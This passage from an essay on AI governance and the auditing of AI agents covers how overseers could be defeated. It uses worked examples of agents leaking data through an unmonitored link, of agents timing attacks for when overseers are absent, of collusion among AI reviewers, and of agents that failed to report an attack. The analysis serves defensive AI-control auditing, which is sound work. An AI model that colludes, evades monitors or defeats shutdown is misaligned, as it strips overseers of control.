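Legislation would remove much of this difficulty. Amodei prefers regulation of all US frontier companies, partly because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative objects that the rules would protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. That could be true even if the rules also made AI safer, and it gives the smaller companies a reason to resist them. The president has shown little interest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over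 the world "a HOAX".

### Developers outside the agreement

Suppose every leading US company did comply. In December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Sebastian Raschka estimated that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months.

If the leading companies are three months ahead, slowing down can delay a dangerous capability by at most three months. Suppose they would reach it in January, and an outsider working at an unchanged pace would reach it in April. If they delay past April, the outsider gets there first. The limit is the same whether they stop completely or spread the delay over a year. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

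The real limit may be looser. Raschka's estimate compares public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. Outsiders that depend on copying the leaders may also slow down when the leaders do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and to stop the unauthorised training of new models on the outputs of American ones. These measures would lengthen the lead, but they would also make the third step of Amodei's plan, bringing China into the agreement, harder. China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed the proposal as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

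By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic agreement can't be enough. The group favors pausing AI research immediately, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international deal. Both sides accept that outsiders limit what American companies can achieve alone, but they disagree about how much time safety needs and whether China would ever agree to a deal.

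### Two companies and one secret

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about weaknesses that researchers at each company had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (News, *OpenAI, Anthropic identify vulnerabilities in internet encryption systems*, 2026). In the statement, published by OpenAI among others, the companies said that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which doesn't share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. The statement came three days after the government announcement that had referred to the discoveries. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long they took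 to coordinate before the statement.

They had cooperated on a narrow matter before. In 2025 they tested each other's models for safety problems, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes. The cryptography case had several advantages over a general slowdown:

- Only two companies had to agree. At 90 percent reliability each, both keep their word 81 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for all six.
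- The government already knew about the findings and advised on what to disclose and when, which is close to the mediating role that Amodei had requested in September.
- Restraint cost them little. A company that published a way to break common encryption would endanger its own systems and customers, so it had good reason to keep quiet whatever the other did. That makes this an easier problem than the assurance game.
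- The remedy doesn't depend on outsiders. Once a company has replaced the weak cryptography in a system, these weaknesses no longer threaten that system's new traffic, whoever else discovers them.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't agree to slow their research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The wider slowdown has the same problem, because it wouldn't bind outsiders. So while the companies' success is good evidence that rivals can coordinate a disclosure, it only weakly supports the idea that they could coordinate a pause.

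Some of their promises will also be easier to check. Anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which kinds of encryption they offer, so outsiders can test part of the migration themselves. But outsiders can't directly see how fast a company is improving its unreleased models, so they would have to rely on evaluators inside the company.

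## Verification methods that bound the two sides in opposite directions

Model checkers are programs that search the states a system can reach to find out whether a precisely worded statement about the system is true. If a software system has a known list of agents and moves, a model checker can often compute what a group of those agents could force, but nobody can compute whether a company will keep a promise to slow down.

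Researchers usually write statements about groups in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in the late 1990s. ATL extends the effectivity table from a single round to events that unfold over time. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, give two examples about a self-driving taxi:

- ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩ G ¬fatality. The taxi can drive in such a way that nobody ever dies, whatever everyone else does.
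- ⟨⟨taxi, passenger⟩⟩ F destination. The taxi and the passenger together can make sure that they eventually arrive.

The double brackets contain the coalition, G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not".

Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues note in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) that most requirements about what a system should do amount to claims that authorised users can reach their goals. Many security requirements are claims that unauthorised users cannot compromise the system. A safety audit has to establish both, so it needs a lower bound on the defenders' power and an upper bound on the attackers'.

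### Moves a group surely has and moves it might have

Most real systems have too many states to search, so researchers merge similar states into one. *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017) uses the example of two trains that share a tunnel. When both are waiting, a controller admits the train that has used the tunnel less often. The counts can grow without limit, so the system has infinitely many states. If the model records only which count is smaller, or that they are equal, 162 states remain.

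The smaller model leaves out some detail, so when a train that is behind passes through once, the model has to include two possible outcomes. The counts may now be equal, or that train may still be behind. An auditor faces similar uncertainty when nobody knows exactly what an AI agent can do.

Older methods of simplifying a game could prove that a winning strategy exists, but only for one of the players. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) presents a method that can both prove and disprove such claims when two players take turns. *An Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ball and Kupferman, 2006) extends this approach to many agents who may move at the same time. Each agent has one list of the moves it surely has, which understates its power, and another of the moves it might have, which overstates its power.

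The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Give the coalition only the moves it surely has, and give its opponents every move they might have. If the coalition can still force the outcome, the answer is "true".
2. Otherwise, give the coalition every move it might have, and its opponents only those they surely have. If the coalition still can't force the outcome, the answer is "false".
3. If neither test settles the question, the answer is "unknown". The auditor investigates some of the doubtful moves and tries again.

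A cautious auditor therefore gives the defenders the short list and the attackers the long one, both when checking whether the defenders can force safety and when checking whether the attackers can force harm.

### A leak through one of two links

Suppose a company's AI agent might try to leak stolen data through link 1 or link 2. Two overseers, Ana and Ben, can stop the leak if both cut the link in use within a minute. Each has time to cut only one link, and only Ana's screen shows which one the agent is using. An auditor wants to know whether ⟨⟨Ana, Ben⟩⟩ G ¬leak is true, meaning that Ana and Ben can together guarantee that no leak ever happens.

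If the model lets everyone see everything, the statement is true, because both overseers can cut the link in use. If each overseer must act on their own information, the statement is false, because Ben can't tell the two situations apart and has to do the same thing in both. If he always cuts link 1, the agent can use link 2. The statement is true again if Ana can phone Ben in time.

*Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) represents communication within a coalition as a virtual supervisor who receives every member's observations and tells each member what to do. This is a sensible way to model attackers when the auditor can't rule out private channels between them. For Ana and Ben, it assumes that the call always goes through and takes no time.

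Memory can also change the answer. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, two drones have to visit every location in a small area, reach a target and detect pollution. One sees only its own position, while the other sees only whether the two are in the same place. If each drone chooses its moves using only what it currently observes, they can't guarantee success. If they remember earlier observations, the answer is a qualified yes, because pollution readings in the model are graded rather than true or false. An auditor of AI agents therefore needs to know what the agents can store between steps, including notes in shared files.

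Now suppose the auditor doesn't know whether Ana can reach Ben in time or whether the agent can use link 2.

| | Agent can use link 2 | Agent can't use link 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana can reach Ben in time | they can stop the leak | they can stop the leak |
| Ana can't reach Ben in time | they can't guarantee it | they can stop the leak by always cutting link 1 |

The lower bound on the overseers' power assumes no phone call and an open link 2, in which case the overseers can't guarantee safety. The upper bound assumes a call and a closed link 2, in which case they can guarantee it. Because the bounds disagree, the result is "unknown", even though the overseers can stop the leak in three of the four combinations of call and link. The auditor can settle the question by confirming either that the call works or that link 2 is closed. Proving that a link is closed is probably easier than proving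 that Ben will always answer his phone within a minute.

A model checker can return "true" even when the overseers haven't agreed on a plan. Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, point out that each member in this kind of joint strategy has to know only their own part, not the whole plan. The checker would therefore return "true" for the two operators with switches A and B even if nobody had told them which to pull. The auditor has to check separately that Ana and Ben have their instructions.

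As with the patrolling guards, the optimistic calculation is far easier. If everyone sees everything, the time needed to check an ATL statement grows only moderately with the size of the model. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, explain that no program can check every such statement if agents have only their own information and remember everything they have seen. They partly solve this by building a simpler model in which everyone sees everything. Any "true" or "false" answer from this model also holds for the original. If the answer is "unknown", they refine the model, but they can't guarantee that this will ever produce a definite answer.

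For attackers, then, caution makes the calculation easier, because the auditor can assume they share everything they know. For defenders, caution makes it harder.

### An audit in numbers

Suppose an attack succeeds if two AI agents synchronise their actions and the overseers fail to shut the system down. A shutdown requires two of the three overseers to respond in time, and each does so with probability 0.8. In tests, the agents synchronise 40 percent of the time.

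If the auditor assumes perfect coordination on both sides, the risk is zero, because the overseers always stop the attack. If the overseers respond independently at the measured rate, at least two respond with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the shutdown fails 10.4 percent of the time. Multiplying this by the agents' 40 percent gives a risk of about 4 percent. If the agents always synchronise and the overseers all fail at the same moments, the risk is 20 percent.

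But overseers failing in pairs can be worse than all three failing together. Suppose each of the three pairs is away on a different 10 percent of days. Each overseer is then away 20 percent of the time, but the system can't be shut down on 30 percent of days. No pattern with the same absence rates can be worse, because every failed shutdown requires at least two absences, and the three overseers average only 0.6 absences a day in total.

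| Agents synchronise | Overseers always respond | They respond independently | They fail together | They fail in the worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 10.4% | 20% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 0% | 4.2% | 8% | 12% |

Unless the auditor knows how often the overseers are absent at the same time, the cautious figure is 30 percent, more than seven times the 4.2 percent that the measured values suggest. Even the 30 percent figure holds only if the attack comes at a random moment. If the agents can see who is on duty, they can wait until two overseers are away.

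The 0.8 is uncertain too. Suppose it comes from 20 drills in which an overseer responded in time 16 times. An overseer whose true rate was 60 percent would do at least this well about one time in twenty. If all three overseers had a rate of 60 percent and responded independently, the shutdown would fail 35 percent of the time.

### When attackers' difficulties may count

The figure of 40 percent can help a company estimate its average losses or decide which of two systems to repair first. It is a poor basis for calling a system safe, because it describes particular agents under particular conditions. If failed attempts to synchronise go unnoticed and the agents can try five times, they will synchronise at least once 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), assuming the attempts are independent. If the overseers also respond independently, the risk rises from 4.2 to 9.6 percent, which removes most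 of the reduction in risk attributed to the agents' poor coordination.

In the three-valued method, a move stays on the attackers' long list until the auditor can show that they can't make it. A move they can make only 40 percent of the time therefore stays on the list. If one agent lacks a permission the attack requires, coordination within the group can't supply it.

A defender can also create an obstacle that remains even if the attackers coordinate perfectly. Suppose a bank has ten approving agents and randomly picks two of them for each payment. If two agents collude, there is a 1 in 45 chance that the bank picks both. They can't improve these odds by communicating better, as long as they can't predict or influence the draw. But the bank has to limit their attempts, because over 100 fraudulent requests there is an 89 percent chance that it picks the pair at least once.

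### Buterin's barriers to collusion

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, offer some experience with obstacles of this kind. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add new records, and a group with more than half of the computing power can rewrite recent history. *I'm Shocked, Shocked To Find Collusion Going On* (2018) explains that the security of such open systems generally depends on participants making their choices independently, which is the opposite of perfect coordination.

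Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, questioned how far anyone can rely on that independence in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020). Miners with about 90 percent of Bitcoin's computing power had once appeared on the same conference panel. Buterin thought substantial barriers to collusion remained even so:

- Moral barriers. Dividing up control reminds people that seizing it would be a serious wrong.
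- Failed negotiations. A company that the others need may keep demanding more for its help until the plan stalls.
- Risk of defection. One of the companies, or one of its employees, may refuse to take part and alert the public.
- Counter-coordination. Everyone else can copy the system, remove the attackers' power and continue without them.

These barriers hinder harmful plans far more than harmless ones. Ethereum's miners could easily agree to raise a technical limit on the network, but this didn't mean they could agree as easily to attack it. Ordinary cooperation therefore shows that a group has the technical means to coordinate, but not that it would manage to collude.

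Some of these barriers may be weaker for AI agents. Copies of one model with the same goal have little to bargain over. METR found no agents that reported the attack on Hugging Face to anyone outside the group. Moral restraint and the risk of defection both depend on the agents' motives, which new instructions or further training could change. An auditor therefore shouldn't remove a move from the attackers' list just because the agents have so far seemed reluctant to make it.

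A designer can make defection easier or agreements harder to enforce. Buterin gives the example of the secret ballot. Voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to, so a vote buyer can't tell whether the sellers voted as agreed. Rewards for whistleblowers give each member of a conspiracy a reason to betray the others.

Counter-coordination is a power of the defenders, so the auditor has to prove that the defenders can use it. Buterin's example is Steem, the blockchain behind the social media site Steemit. The entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that ran Steemit, along with 20 percent of the Steem tokens in circulation. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the community tried to change the rules to limit Sun's voting power. Sun then persuaded several cryptocurrency exchanges to vote with the millions of tokens they held.

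After attackers took control of Steem, many long-time users moved to a new blockchain, Hive, which kept most of the old rules but deleted most of the coins that had supported the takeover. Their move made control of Steem worth less. It worked because people could copy the software and the records, and because enough of them agreed on which copy to use. A company could similarly restore a damaged database from a backup, but it couldn't make a trade secret confidential again after an agent had published it.

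### Why dispersed participants can be cheap to bribe

Spreading power among many small participants makes it harder for them to conspire by themselves. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) showed that it can also make them cheaper for an outsider to bribe.

Earlier work by the economist Eric Budish assumed that a briber would have to compensate miners for everything they would lose if the attack destroyed the currency. Newman pointed out that a small miner's choice hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. If the miner's future earnings are worth U, the earnings lost during the attack are worth u, and taking part raises the chance of success by at most ε, then the expected cost of taking part is at most

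u + εU.

Suppose each of 100 miners expects future earnings of $1 million and has at most a 1 percent chance of deciding whether the attack succeeds. Compensating them all for the full loss would cost $100 million, while compensating them only for the effect of their own choices would cost $1 million, plus the small amount they would have earned during the attack.

Newman applied this to an attack that would reverse about a day of Bitcoin transactions. If the miners willing to take part had 60 percent of the computing power, and none had more than 5 percent, the expected cost was just under 12,200 bitcoins, or about $310 million at the time. The cost by Budish's method, with a slightly higher estimate of future earnings, was more than 1.2 million bitcoins. The low figure depends on the miners trusting the briber to pay, since in the worst case the payments could reach 2.35 million bitcoins.

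The defenders have trouble responding. Miners could agree to resist, but Newman explains that they can't easily commit to it, and the briber can redesign the payments to undermine their agreement. In one version of the attack, two miners with 15 percent of the mining power each could block it if they acted together. The law might also deter an attack, but perhaps not if the briber is anonymous or abroad.

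Ethereum has a better defence because those who validate its records put down a deposit and lose much of it if they support two conflicting versions. They lose it even if the attack would have succeeded without them, so bribing them costs nearly as much as Budish's method suggests. An auditor can give credit for such a penalty if the attackers have something to lose and can't cancel the penalty, but an AI agent may have nothing comparable at stake.

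The same reasoning applies to any large committee. If fifty managers vote on a risky project, each may think their vote makes little difference and accept a small favour in exchange for it. An auditor who treats the number of voters as protection may therefore have overlooked the easiest attack.

### The cost of assuming that every AI colludes

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later writing against assuming that advanced AI systems will collude. An auditor who makes this assumption gives no credit to checks in which one AI reviews another's work, although these may be among the most useful. Drexler thinks designers can make collusion unlikely by using different kinds of systems, giving them separate tasks and rewarding them for finding one another's mistakes. A single honest reviewer could then expose a plan to deceive people.

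Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) replies to this general idea by arguing that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, for instance by reasoning about each other's code. A less speculative reply is that Drexler's argument requires reviewers that differ in practice, since five reviewers that always decide alike are no more likely to expose a conspiracy than one. The agents' silence in July 2026 is only weak evidence against Drexler, because most of them were copies of one model and nobody had set them up to check one another.

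Too much caution can make a system less safe if it leads people to abandon a good check. The table below uses results from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, on the assumption that a colluding reviewer would approve everything and that people would refuse dangerous commands at the same rate as before.

| Who must approve | Dangerous commands let through if the AI reviewer is honest | If it colludes |
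|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 11% | 100% |
| Person | 86% | 86% |
| Both | 10% | 86% |

The person alone does better than the AI reviewer alone only if the reviewer is more than about 85 percent likely to collude, though an auditor who looks only at the last column might recommend replacing the reviewer with a person. Requiring both is better than relying on either alone unless collusion is certain, and even then it is no worse than relying on the person. It takes more time, and people may read less carefully if they know an AI has already checked the command, which would raise the 86 percent. Assuming collusion therefore makes sense when estimating the worst case, but not when deciding whether the reviewer is worth having.

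The three-valued method can also be too cautious. If the auditor gives the attackers every move anyone can imagine, almost no system will pass, and the audit won't help a company choose between a good design and a bad one. An auditor can avoid this by reporting both a worst-case figure and an expected one, and listing the doubtful moves that account for the difference so the company knows what to investigate first.

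### Which frictions count, and for how long

These sources support giving credit for an obstacle in the worst-case estimate only if it would hold against attackers who coordinate perfectly.

| What hinders the attackers | Credit in the worst case | Evidence needed | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lack a permission | full | testers fail to get around it, even through updates and repairs | permissions, software or connections change |
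| A random draw picks the approvers | the odds of the draw | agents can't predict the draw, and the system limits retries | more agents come under common control |
| They lose a deposit by taking part | the cost it adds | attackers can't cancel or avoid the penalty | the possible gain from an attack grows |
| A monitor reads their messages | only for the channels and methods tested | testers who know about the monitor fail to evade it | models or channels change |
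| They coordinate badly or seem unwilling | none | tests can inform only the expected figure | models, instructions or tools change |

Testers who fail to get around an obstacle don't prove that nobody can. If an attack works 3 percent of the time, there is about a one in twenty chance that 100 independent attempts will all fail. The testers also need to know how the obstacle works, since real attackers may find out.

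The auditor should credit the defenders only with what they have shown they can do in unannounced drills. The drills should cover the whole task, from noticing the problem to completing the shutdown, including at night and at weekends. The auditor should then use the low end of the range that the drills support and assume the worst pattern of joint failure, unless there are records of how the overseers' failures coincide. New staff, a different rota or a faster system to supervise are reasons to repeat the drills.

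Even a small change on the attackers' side can make a test result out of date. In the COLOSSEUM experiments, the wording of the instructions alone affected how much colluding agents gained. Anyone who can edit those instructions could make such a change without changing the model, so the auditor needs to know about new instructions as well as new models.
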